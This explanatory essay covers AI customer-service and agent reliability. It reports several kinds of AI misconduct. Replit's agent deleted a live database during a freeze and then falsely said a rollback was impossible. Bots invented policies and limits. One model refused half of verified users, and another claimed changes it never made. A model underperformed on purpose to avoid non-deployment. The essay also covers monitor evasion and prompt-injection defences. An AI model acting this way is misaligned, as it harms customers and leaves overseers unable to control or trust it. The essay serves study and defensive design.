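According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench includes some tasks that the agent must refuse and others that it must carry out correctly, so an agent that refuses everything does badly. But simulated customers are often too polite, a problem that *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) calls "benevolence bias". *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) adds customers who ask for unavailable services, go off topic, write incomplete messages, or become abusive and threatening.

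Simulated customers may also be right too often when they object. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) examined conversations in which an assistant had disagreed with the user. Real users pushed back 19.3% of the time when the assistant was right and 23.8% when it was wrong. A simulated user did so 21.1% and 48.8% of the time. If an assistant is wrong in one disagreement out of ten, an objection from a real user raises the probability of error to about 12%, while one from the simulated user raises it to 20%. An assistant that gives way easily could therefore score better in tests with simulated customers than it would with real ones. The analysis was exploratory and another model judged who was right, so the figures are uncertain.

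Basta and colleagues also tested their seven models as support agents. The policy let the agent change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed that the user had passed verification. Users who had failed or skipped verification pressed for the change by claiming authority, saying that others agreed, repeating the request or citing a source. Five models never made the change without verification in 960 conversations each, and they acted on at least 98% of verified requests. One of the five was Llama, which had abandoned nearly every right answer in the other experiment.

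Sycophancy in answers is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will break a clear rule. The rule in this test was unusually clear, because the system message gave the agent all the information it needed. For each of these five models, the researchers had also kept only the scenarios it handled correctly without pressure. The two smallest models did worse. Ministral 3B made the change without valid verification in 58 of 672 conversations, 45 of them after a claim of authority. Ministral 8B did so in only 1.3% of cases, but it refused 50.4% of verified users and told another 20.0% that it had made the change when it hadn't.

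In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) built 2,500 scenarios from real complaints about airlines, hotels, shops and other services. Customers revealed the details gradually, and agents often offered compensation before hearing them. In 92% of conversations, Qwen3-32B made an offer in its first reply, when customers had revealed less than a fifth of the relevant information. Aggressive customers could push agents into accommodating them too much, while agents often took too little initiative with passive customers.

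Most models offered more for serious complaints than for minor ones, so the reasons had some influence. A written procedure raised GPT-5's average score for fair handling from 3.45 to 3.92 out of 5, while its average compensation fell slightly. The scenarios leave out companies' full policies. Ng and colleagues also did not compare the models with human agents, who might be just as generous under the same pressure.

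### Cursor's invented login policy

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI programming tool made by Anysphere, were logged out when they switched devices. One user contacted support and received an email signed "Sam", which called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Fortune reported that Sam was an AI bot and that the policy did not exist.

Users posted the reply on Reddit and Hacker News, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* records reports of cancelled subscriptions. A person, Cursor's cofounder Michael Truell, corrected the error, writing on Reddit, "We have no such policy." He called the email an incorrect response from a front-line support bot. According to eWeek, he later explained that a security update had caused the logouts.

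A customer arguing with Sam would have had little evidence to use. She could say that she used several devices and had never heard of the rule, but Sam had called the policy new, so her experience didn't contradict it. Only someone with access to Cursor's policies could show that this one didn't exist. Even if Sam had backed down, she couldn't have known whether the retraction was any more accurate than the original claim. Making Sam more responsive to argument would not have solved this problem unless it could also check a list of real policies.

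An assistant can also hold its position by inventing a reason. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a simulated billing agent running on Kimi-K2.5. A customer who had received a refund still wanted to formally dispute the original charge. The agent replied that the system would automatically reject any dispute after a refund, although nothing in its policy supported this. It presented a refusal as a technical limit, which made further argument look pointless.

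### Does a security role need firmness?

Security staff may object that an assistant that can change accounts shouldn't be open to argument at all. Attackers are practised at arguing, and a wrongly changed address can do far more harm than a delayed reset.

*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) provides a way to weigh losing right answers against keeping wrong ones. In 6,925 debates, three copies of a model answered a question and then discussed it. Keeping the first majority answer every time would have prevented 251 changes from right to wrong, but also 804 changes from wrong to right. Firmness would therefore have been better only if losing a right answer was more than 3.2 times as bad as keeping a wrong one. The ratio will differ in customer support, but handing an account to a thief could easily be more than three times as bad as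 a delay, so the objection is a good one for actions like that.

However, it doesn't justify resisting every reason. The five models that followed the verification policy resisted claims of authority and repeated demands, but acted almost every time the system confirmed the user's identity. A security role needs this kind of firmness, which produces a large difference between how often a model makes authorised and unauthorised changes. Ministral 8B also rarely made an unauthorised change, but it turned away half of the people who were entitled to one.

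The assistant can also be firm about an action while staying open to correction on facts. It can refuse to change an address without proof and still accept that it misquoted the return policy, since admitting that mistake doesn't help an attacker.

Even an assistant that is firm in the right way can fail an honest customer when its evidence is wrong. After an Instagram takeover, the account record held the thief's address. An assistant that trusted only that record would have accepted the thief and refused the owner, whatever she said. She would have needed a person with the authority to look beyond the record.

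## Can an assistant explain what it did wrong?

Anyone who takes up such a customer's case will want to know what went wrong, and asking the assistant seems to be the quickest way to find out. It will nearly always give an answer. In July 2025, a programming agent made by Replit gave several answers about one accident, ranging from true to plainly false.

### The deleted database

Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app by describing what he wanted to Replit's agent in plain English. He had ordered a freeze, forbidding the agent to change anything without his permission. SaaStr says he warned it eleven times in capital letters. The agent still deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

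Lemkin questioned the agent and posted its replies. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent admitted running commands without authorisation, said it had panicked when database queries came back empty, and called the episode "a catastrophic failure on my part". It also told Lemkin that he could not roll back to an earlier saved version because it had destroyed them all. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

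| The agent's statement | What could confirm or refute it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| It ran a database command during the freeze without permission | The record of commands and the chat | Replit's chief executive confirmed that the agent had deleted live data |
| It panicked when queries returned nothing | The record could show the empty results, but not panic | Unconfirmed |
| It had destroyed every version, so a rollback was impossible | Replit's documentation, or an attempt at a rollback | False |

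The agent's admission could have come from a log. An agent can usually look back at its earlier commands and their results, and anyone with the same log can check what it reports. But the log still needs interpreting. According to LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), the agent named the command "npm run db:push". This runs whatever the project has defined as "db:push", so an investigator would also need the project's files and the database's own records to see what the command did.

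The agent's claim that it panicked looks more like a plausible guess. People who destroy something in a hurry often say that they panicked, and a model trained on human writing can produce the same explanation without any matching inner state. SaaStr, the customer, still repeated the claim, in quotation marks, in its later analysis of how the deletion happened.

A third possible source is introspection, in which a model accesses an internal state and reports it. The agent's answer would be introspective if something in its processing resembled panic and the answer depended on that state. Lemkin could not have distinguished introspection from a guess by reading the chat, because both would produce the same words.

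Ignorance explains the agent's false claim about the rollback at least as well as deception, which is how SaaStr describes it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. But The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide said a rollback also reverses database changes, so either the agent or Lemkin could have looked it up.

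### Is it a mistake to ask?

Benj Edwards, a reporter at the technology site Ars Technica, generalised from the case in *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (August 2025). He argues that people question chatbots because they are used to questioning other people, and that this habit misleads them.

Part of his case is that there is nobody to ask, only a program that continues a text, although a name such as ChatGPT suggests an individual who remembers what it did. This is a fair warning, but the program's answer can still be good evidence if it depends on the facts, just as a till receipt is good evidence of a sale. The warning applies most strongly when the program that answers is not the one that acted. For example, when Anthropic's filters pass a request from Claude Fable 5.1 to the older Opus 4.8, one model may be explaining what another did.

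Edwards also argues that a model has little information about the system around it. It can draw only on its training, its instructions and whatever it can look up, and the assistant may include other models and software that these don't cover. The rollback claim is a clear example. Instagram's assistant may also have had no information about the faulty code that sent out the reset links. But an operator can supply some of the missing information, and Replit set out to do so by making its agent search the documentation.

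His claim that models cannot usefully introspect is more doubtful. He cites a 2024 study by Binder and colleagues, in which models learned to predict their own behaviour on simple tasks but not on harder ones. Predicting behaviour is a different task from explaining it afterwards, and later experiments have found a weak ability to introspect.

Finally, Edwards says that the question shapes the answer. A worried question encourages a worried reply, so Lemkin's alarm may have led the agent to explain why the data was lost instead of checking whether it was. This explanation fits the evidence on sycophancy, but it was also made after the fact. Testing it would require asking the same agent the question many times from the same point in the conversation, in both alarmed and neutral wording.

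The argument is weakest against an agent that can read its own log. If staff ask such an agent which account it refunded, it can find the tool call and quote it, which requires neither a personality nor introspection. However, the harness has to keep the log, because an agent's own record can be wrong, as Ash's triumphant post about its "nuclear" option was. The agent also has to report what it finds, and programming agents often did so only when asked directly.

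A log seldom shows why an agent did something. It might show that a search returned two customers with the same surname and that the assistant then entered the wrong account number, but not why it chose that number. If the assistant guesses at the reason, another model could read the same log and make the same guess. The assistant's own explanation is worth more than an outsider's only if the assistant has some access to its own processing that the outsider lacks, which researchers call privileged access.

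### Experiments on introspection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Claude models for introspection by altering their internal activity and asking whether they noticed. Lindsey knew what the alteration was, and so could check the model's report against it.

To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activity just before it answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activity for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its processing, added the pattern to its activity in some trials, and asked whether it detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, reported the injection before mentioning the word, and identified the concept. The order matters because a model that has already written "dust"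 for no apparent reason could work out the answer by reading its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1, which did best along with Opus 4, succeeded in about 20% of trials with the most effective settings. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injected patterns also did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions, so they had not simply made it more agreeable.

In this experiment, a yes was therefore strong evidence of an injection, but a no was very weak evidence against one. Suppose half of all trials contain an injection, and the model wrongly says no in 80% of those and correctly says no in all the others. A no then lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44% (0.8 ÷ 1.8).

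Success also depended on the question. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injected thoughts, 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection. Someone investigating a real error is more likely to have to ask a general question like this, because they don't know in advance what to ask about. Even successful replies included details that nobody could verify, such as that a thought seemed "overly intense", and the model may have invented them.

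Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to questioning an assistant about a mistake. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's turn and then asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for bread into the model's internal activity before the word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state and was not just a guess from the visible text. The second answer was still false, since Lindsey had put the word there.

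Evidence for privileged access is mixed elsewhere too. Binder and colleagues found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) found no such advantage when it compared what open models said about sentences with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. Lindsey also notes that models can misdescribe how they calculate. An assistant that has multiplied 5 by 16 may describe the method taught in schools even if it used a different one internally.

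Macar, Yang and colleagues conclude in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that the ability to detect injected thoughts comes largely from the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that even a small model, DeepSeek-7B, learned to identify injected concepts it had not seen in training. Future assistants may therefore do better than Opus 4.1. However, an injected thought is an artificial disturbance, and neither result shows that a model can explain an ordinary error such as a wrong account number.

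Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, conclude from their review that current models show only "quasi-introspection". Their standard is very demanding because they are interested in systems that could redesign themselves, which would need an adequate description of their own workings. A support assistant would only need to tell staff reliably why it chose one account over another, but the experiments don't show that models can do this either.

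### Models that rate their own conduct

A model might give useful information about its general tendencies even if it can't explain a particular action. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested this in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. Such narrow training can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then tried to reverse the effect by training the models on right answers or secure code. At each stage they measured harmfulness with 320 provocative prompts and asked the models to rate themselves, without showing them examples of their own behaviour.

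Across 15 versions of the models, self-rated and measured harmfulness largely rose and fell together, with a rank correlation of 0.79 (1 would mean that both ranked the versions in the same order). But when models trained on wrong trivia answers were then trained on right ones, their self-ratings fell more than their measured harmfulness did. On a scale from 0 to 1, average measured harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43, while the average self-rating fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The full-size model had mostly recovered, with a measured score of 0.18, so most of the remaining gap came from the two smaller models.

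The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the measured one used the most harmful of ten replies to each prompt, but an operator who asked one of the smaller models whether the repair had worked would still have received false reassurance. Vaugrante and colleagues also acknowledge that the models may have learned to describe themselves as harmful the same way they learned to be harmful, without any introspection. A general tendency also doesn't explain a particular error, since a harmless assistant can still refund the wrong customer.

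### Training a model to confess

Another approach is to train a model to report when it breaks its instructions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a separate report after its answer when a system message instructs it to. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts and judgement calls. During training, a second model scores the report only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated.

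*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model should get more reward for confessing honestly than for lying. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution, training will favour the fake. A lie in the confession might also fool the grader half the time, but the model can easily support an honest admission by showing how it cheated. Honesty is rewarded more as long as the grader accepts honest admissions more than half the time.

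OpenAI tested this with a grader that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and it learned to add false labels, such as "(12)" after a sentence of 11 words. The grader caught fewer of these failures as training went on. The same grader also scored the model's confessions, but these became almost completely accurate because the grader could recognise the problem once the model had pointed it out.

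In tests designed to provoke violations, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions, so it understates the share of violations that went unconfessed. That share would be about 9% if the model broke its instructions in half of the cases, and 22% if it did so in a fifth of them.

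Almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. This is encouraging about deliberate cheating, but it limits how useful confessions are in customer support. An assistant that knowingly skipped an identity check to close a ticket might well confess, but one that paid the $80 refund to a customer with the same surname, and saw only a confirmation, would probably report that it had followed every instruction.

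A model can also confess to an action without giving its reason. In one test, researchers told the model that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, which gave it a motive to fail on purpose. Most of its apparent failures to confess were borderline cases in which it admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it did so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer the questions in the request honestly but not mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

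In principle, a confession could draw on more than the visible record, because the model can still use the internal activity that produced its answer. Barak and colleagues had not yet tested whether this helps. They propose comparing a model's confessions about its own transcripts with its confessions about another model's, which would directly test for privileged access.

Agents can also report problems while they work. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, trained agents to call a reporting tool when they covertly misbehaved. For GPT-4.1, this cut the rate of undetected successful attacks from 56% to 6%. This method, too, is aimed at misconduct, and an agent can't report a mistake it hasn't noticed.

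### Why written reasoning may not show the cause

If a model wrote out its reasoning before acting, an investigator can read that instead of asking for an explanation later. In one example from the word-counting test, the model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts were hard to ensure and that an approximation would have to do, but then presented its false counts as exact in the finished letter. The experiments by Jia and colleagues also showed that written reasoning can affect what an agent does next.

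A model doesn't necessarily write down everything that affects its action. A large internal computation produces each word, and much of it never appears as text. The model also generates its written reasoning, so it can cite a more respectable influence there or omit the real one. This happened in the first half of one agent's reasoning, before the agent changed an account password for an attacker.

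Researchers can look for hidden influences by adding a hint or a source of bias to a question and checking whether a monitor can tell that it affected the answer. Barak and colleagues found that in many such tests a monitor did worse with the model's confession than with its reasoning, though in some cases the confession improved the result. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from AI companies, universities and public institutes, describes readable reasoning as a unique opportunity to spot an intent to misbehave, but notes that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed.

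Visible reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, identified more than twenty ways current oversight methods could degrade, and warned that text-based reasoning may not last. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling, when asked, what their reasoning shows. It added that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

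Another method is to examine the model's internal activity directly. Anthropic's interpretability team said in December 2026 that translating this activity into text was proving practical and that some of the company's monitors already relied on it. The team did not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. They could help an investigator because they don't depend on what the model writes. However, a shop that uses a commercial model over the internet generally can't access its internal activity.

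### Questioning an assistant after an error

If the shop discovers that the $80 refund for the five shirts went to another customer with the same surname, staff should save the log and switch off the assistant's tools before questioning it. Otherwise the assistant may try to repair the damage and change the evidence, or remove the means of checking, as Ash did. Staff should also ask in neutral terms what happened, because "Why did you ignore the account number?" already suggests an answer.

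The assistant's reply can save time by suggesting where to look. The assistant may point to a search that returned two accounts, mention an instruction that staff had forgotten, or admit to skipping a step. An admission is worth following up quickly, but the investigation should continue even after a denial, since the assistant may never have noticed the error.

Staff then need to check each claim against something other than the assistant's word.

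| The assistant's claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| It refunded $80 to a particular account | The payment system's record |
| Its instructions told it to match customers by surname | The stored instructions and the full text the model received |
| Nobody can reverse the payment | The payment provider's documentation or staff |
| It chose the account because the surname matched | Repeated runs with a different surname |

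The last claim needs an experiment because the log records the choice but not its cause. Staff can run the experiment in a copy of the system that cannot pay anyone. They return to the step just before the choice and run the assistant 20 times with the original records and 20 times with a different surname on the other customer's account. If it picks the wrong account in 15 of the first 20 runs but only 1 of the second 20, the shared surname contributed to the error. If it does so about 15 times in both sets, the explanation is probably wrong. A single run of each would prove little because results vary between runs. The test also needs the same version of the model and the same instructions, and the shop or its supplier may have replaced both by the time the customer complains.

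## Which checks should a support system place outside the assistant?

By the time staff question an assistant about a misdirected refund, the money has gone. A check in the software between the assistant and the payment system could have stopped the refund, whether the assistant had overlooked a wrong account number, accepted an impostor's request or followed an instruction hidden in an email. But every check delays some honest customers or turns them away, so the operator has to decide which actions justify a check.

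### Sorting actions by harm and reversibility

Whether a check belongs outside the assistant depends mostly on how much harm a wrong action can do and whether anyone can undo it. The table sorts six actions from the online shop and one from a security team. The divisions are suggestions, and another company might draw them differently.

| Action | Harm if it goes wrong | What the assistant may do alone | Authorisation check | When a person decides |
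|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quote opening hours or the return policy | A wasted trip, or a promise the shop has to honour | Answer from the current policy page | None | The page doesn't cover the question |
| Freeze an account after a report of theft | The owner can't use it for a while | Freeze it | A limit on repeated freezes | Somebody disputes the freeze |
| Send a reset link to the address on file | An unwanted email | Send it | Software takes the address from the record, not from the chat | The customer can't open that mailbox |
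| Show an order and its delivery address | A stranger learns where the customer lives | Show it after login | The order belongs to the logged-in account | The customer can't log in |
| Refund $80 | The shop loses the money if the recipient keeps it | Refund up to a limit | Order, amount and original card all match | The refund exceeds the limit or the card has expired |
| Change the account's email address | A thief gets the account and everything in it | Start the request | A code sent to a phone or mailbox already on file, then a delay | The customer has lost access to both |
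| Close a serious security alert | An intruder carries on unnoticed | Summarise and rank the alert | The assistant's access doesn't include closing it | Always |

The same tool can appear in two rows. A reset link sent to the address on file does little harm, but one sent to an address someone has typed into the chat can give away the account. Permission to "send reset links" covers both cases, so the operator has to specify which details the permission allows, such as the address the link goes to.

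Some actions are dangerous only because of what they make possible. If the shop sends its security codes to a customer's phone number, whoever changes that number can pass the next check. Changing the phone number therefore belongs in the same class as changing the email address.

Reversing an action doesn't always reverse the harm. Meta could return stolen Instagram accounts to their owners, but it couldn't take back any private information the thieves had seen. In its letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta said this might have included direct messages, dates of birth and contact details.

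Freezing an account is the opposite case, because it protects the customer and staff can lift the freeze in a minute. An assistant can reasonably do it on weak evidence, even in the middle of the night. A spiteful stranger could get an account frozen to annoy its owner, so the table includes a limit, but the stranger would gain nothing else.

### Checks before an action takes effect

An authorisation check should compare a tool call with facts that nobody can change from the chat. For example, a shop's software records which account a customer has logged in to. When the assistant requests a refund for an order, the software looks up which account placed it and refuses if the accounts differ, whatever the customer has told the assistant.

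This comparison would have stopped the $80 refund to another customer with the same surname, and it would stop an injected instruction that names somebody else's order. It would not stop a thief who had logged in with a stolen password, or prevent the assistant from refunding the wrong one of the customer's own two orders. It would also block some people with an honest reason to ask, such as a father asking about a parcel his daughter ordered.

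The check can also contain a bug, which is how Meta explains the Instagram takeovers. An operator can look for such bugs by regularly sending forbidden calls, such as a reset to an unrelated address, straight to the tool. Testing through the chat is not enough, because if the assistant declines the request, the forbidden call never reaches the tool. The bug then stays hidden until an attacker words the request in a way the assistant accepts.

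Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access its job requires. The shop's refund tool, for example, needs a field for the order number but not for a destination, because software can return the money to the card used for the purchase. An assistant can't send a refund to a stranger even if it tries. Replit's programming agent deleted a live database, which it couldn't have done if it had access only to a test copy.

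Limits should also be enforced outside the assistant, and they have to apply to totals, since an assistant can split a $160 refund into two of $80. Harm within the limits can still get through. For example, a fraudster with 100 accounts can collect a $20 goodwill refund on each and take $2,000 without exceeding any single limit. Least privilege also inconveniences honest customers whose cases are unusual, such as when the original card has expired and only a member of staff can send the money elsewhere.

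A customer who asks to change their email address may have lost their login, so the shop needs other proof, such as a code sent to a phone or mailbox already on the account. At the invented rates used earlier, if 100 of 20,000 requests were fraudulent, the code would stop 99 of the frauds and hold up 1,990 honest customers. Those customers would need another route, and if its checks are lax, impostors will use it too.

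A code also fails if the thief controls the customer's mailbox, or phones her pretending to be the shop and asks her to read it out. A message that says "Use this code to change your account's email address", instead of giving only the number, can help against the phone call because it gives her a reason to be suspicious.

A delay gives the shop a second chance to catch a thief. The shop could hold a new email address for three days and send the old address a notice with a link to cancel the change. This protects owners who read the notice in time, but not those who ignore it. A thief who controls the old mailbox can also use the link to cancel the real owner's attempt to recover the account. Three days is a long wait for an honest customer, particularly one who sells through the account. A delay also works only for actions that take effect later, so it can't help once a stranger has seen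 a customer's address.

Prompt injection calls for a different design, which keeps untrusted text away from powerful tools. One model, without any tools, reads the customer's email and fills in a form with an order number, an amount and a reason chosen from a list. Software checks the entries. A second model, which can request refunds, sees only the form. If the email contains an instruction to send out other customers' addresses, the form has no field for it. A security team can do the same with alerts by substituting numbers for file names chosen by an intruder.

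The first model may still follow the injected text, but the worst it can do is fill in the form wrongly. The design's main gap is that a permitted field can carry a false order number or amount, so the authorisation check remains necessary. A box for "other comments" would let any injected text through again. Customers whose requests don't fit the form, such as the one who wanted her order cancelled "as agreed below", have to wait for a person.

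A simpler version suits a small shop with one assistant. Once the assistant reads an outside document, the software removes the refund tool for the rest of the conversation unless a staff member restores it. More customers will then have to wait for staff, including everyone who attaches a harmless receipt.

### When should the assistant act alone?

These checks establish whether an action is allowed, but not whether it is right. A customer may be entitled to a refund and still receive the wrong amount. The shop could have staff review every refund, but reviews cost money, so it needs a rule for when to escalate.

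Let p be the chance that the assistant is right, L the loss if it is wrong and C the cost of a review. Acting alone costs (1 − p) × L on average. If a review catches every error, it costs C and nothing more. The assistant should therefore act alone only if

(1 − p) × L < C, or equivalently p > 1 − C ÷ L.

With illustrative figures of $500 for the loss and $10 for a review, p must exceed 98%. An assistant that is 99% sure expects to lose 0.01 × $500, or $5, so under the rule it goes ahead without review. If it is right only 22% of the time, it loses 0.78 × $500, or $390, on average, which is 39 times the cost of the review. The 99% and 22% are Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate and success rate on the programming tasks. Support work is usually easier, so the example shows how the rule can fail, not how much a shop would lose.

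The p in the rule has to be the real success rate, which the operator can measure on past cases. The table assumes that a review costs $10. Its last column gives the number of randomly chosen cases that staff would have to check, without finding an error, to be 95% confident that the assistant meets the threshold.

| Loss from an error | Assistant may act alone above | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|---|
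| $20 | 50% | 5 |
| $80 | 87.5% | 23 |
| $500 | 98% | 149 |
| $10,000 | 99.9% | 2,995 |

A company can check in a morning whether an assistant is reliable enough to handle small refunds. When a mistake could cause a large loss, few companies will have enough data to show this, and they would have to test again with each new version of the model. Limiting the possible loss is often easier than proving the assistant reliable. If software caps a refund at $50, the assistant needs to be right only 80% of the time.

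An assistant's stated confidence often distinguishes its successes from its failures hardly better than chance, so the operator will usually do better to apply the rule to whole types of action. If refunds over $200 go wrong 4% of the time and each failure loses $500, the average loss is $20 per refund. Under the rule, staff should review all of these refunds, including those the assistant says it is 99% confident about.

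Reviews also miss errors. If a review catches a share r of them, it is worth its cost only when (1 − p) × r × L exceeds C. With r at 50%, the threshold in the $500 example falls from 98% to 96% because the review prevents less loss, even though the assistant is no safer. Lin and colleagues argue that a confidence score at the final step comes too late, and that the key question during a run is whether a wrong step now would change the outcome. For a refund, the latest useful time for a review is therefore just before payment.

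The rule fails when attackers can choose the action. Suppose one request in 200 to change an email address is fraudulent and each theft costs $500. The average loss is $2.50, so under the rule the shop would let every change through. But that rate comes from a period when thieves had other ways in. Once a video on Telegram shows that the shop asks for no proof, the share of fraudulent requests will rise, and at one in 50 the average loss reaches the rule's limit. An operator should therefore require proof for such changes whatever the past average. The loss must also include what the customer loses, or the shop will have little financial reason to be careful with other people's accounts.

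### What automation saves

The same arithmetic strongly supports letting assistants handle small, routine matters. If 1,000 customers ask for a $20 refund and the assistant gets 3% of them wrong, the errors cost at most $600. Reviewing all 1,000 requests would cost $10,000 and make every customer wait. These figures are again invented, but they could change considerably and review would still cost more than the errors.

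California's legislature weighed these benefits when considering a law on access to human support. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) says chatbots can handle many routine inquiries quickly, cheaply and around the clock, which reduces average response times. It also describes customers caught in endless loops of automated replies, which is especially harmful when they have a disputed transaction or debt. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) acknowledges that chatbots save companies money but says "everybody hates them". Both are lawmakers' summaries that mix fact with opinion, so they are weak evidence of how much time or money chatbots save.

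Response time can also make a chatbot look better than it is, because a useless reply in five seconds counts as a fast response. Time until the problem is solved would be a better measure, and it should include cases that a person finishes. Some suppliers have begun to base their charges on whether the chatbot solves the problem. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), Zendesk, which sells support software, no longer charges for conversations that a human has to finish.

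There is better evidence that assistants can apply a clear rule. Most of the models that Basta and colleagues tested changed email addresses for nearly all verified users and for nobody else. A company with no night staff could offer that service at any hour if software does the verifying. The assistant should be compared with the human help the customer would otherwise get, which at night may be none.

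### Second reviewers

When the escalation rule calls for a review, another model or a person can do it. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1% if their misses are unrelated, but 10% if they miss the same cases. Models are prone to missing the same cases because they can share a bias such as overconfidence.

A reviewing model should therefore receive different information from the assistant. It could receive the proposed tool call, the customer's record and the relevant policy, but not the chat. It would judge whether an $80 refund fits the order without reading the customer's appeal or any text an attacker has planted in the chat. It would miss errors that only the chat reveals, such as a refund for the wrong one of two orders.

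Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily lead to more checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model, building on *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). In the main experiment, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The task description required the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, although each treatment cost $4,000. No program could meet both targets, and the researchers measured which one the agents favoured.

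Each team had a manager and eight programmers, who each wrote one part of the program. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The difference was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. So an operator can't predict how a team will behave from the model's strength or its results on another task.

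Srinivasan and colleagues then added reviewers. In some teams each programmer had a dedicated reviewer, in others the programmers reviewed each other, and in others the manager reviewed everything. No part was finished until its reviewer approved it. None of these arrangements closed the gap on the sepsis task, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system.

The transcripts suggest that teams did worse because their agents were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, after the finding that bystanders are slower to help when others are present. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for testing, discovery and attempted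 repair. They didn't control which runs included testing, so this doesn't prove that a lack of testing caused the gap. The link was also weaker on the news task.

Putting one agent in charge helped more than adding reviewers. This "safety lead" was responsible for the whole system and was allowed to change any part of it. The role and a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements together brought the sepsis results back to the level of single agents. On the news task, they closed the gap with single agents for every model except Opus 4.6, for which they closed it only partly.

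The study covers only Claude models and no support work, and its agents faced conflicting targets more than a risk of careless mistakes. But support desks have similar conflicts, such as between closing tickets quickly and verifying the facts. If one model reads the request, another finds the account and a third approves the payment, each may do its own part correctly while nobody checks that the right customer gets the money. The results support making one reviewer responsible for that check, with the full record of the case and the power to stop the payment.

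Human reviewers can fail in a different way, by approving requests without reading them. If 98% of the refunds in a queue are correct, a clerk who does this is right 98% of the time, and the clerk and the manager may both fail to notice that the review no longer catches errors. The risk grows as the assistant improves, because errors become rarer and the clerk has less reason to expect one.

An operator can measure how attentively staff review refunds by planting errors. Suppose the shop adds 20 wrong refunds to the queue over a month, set up so that they can't pay anyone, and staff catch 12. The reviews then catch about 60% of errors, and the operator can use that figure as r in the escalation rule. Requiring clerks to enter a detail from the order also helps. A clerk who has to type the name on the original order will probably notice if it differs from the name on the refund, whereas a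 clerk can click an "approve" button without reading either name. As with the assistant, the software should withhold the payment until the clerk has typed the name.

### Logs and alarms

Some errors will pass every check, and the damage then depends on how soon somebody notices. If somebody had discovered the Instagram takeovers sooner, each day gained might have spared hundreds of people.

A log helps only if software or staff check it. For account changes, it should record who was logged in, the old and new details, which check the requester passed and what the tool returned. Software can then count unusual events. Suppose the shop normally makes ten email address changes a day and sounds an alarm at 20. If requests arrive independently, chance alone will set off the alarm about once every nine or ten months. A thief who steals 30 accounts a day will almost certainly trigger it on the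 first day. One who steals three a day will go unnoticed for about 23 days on average and take about 70 accounts.

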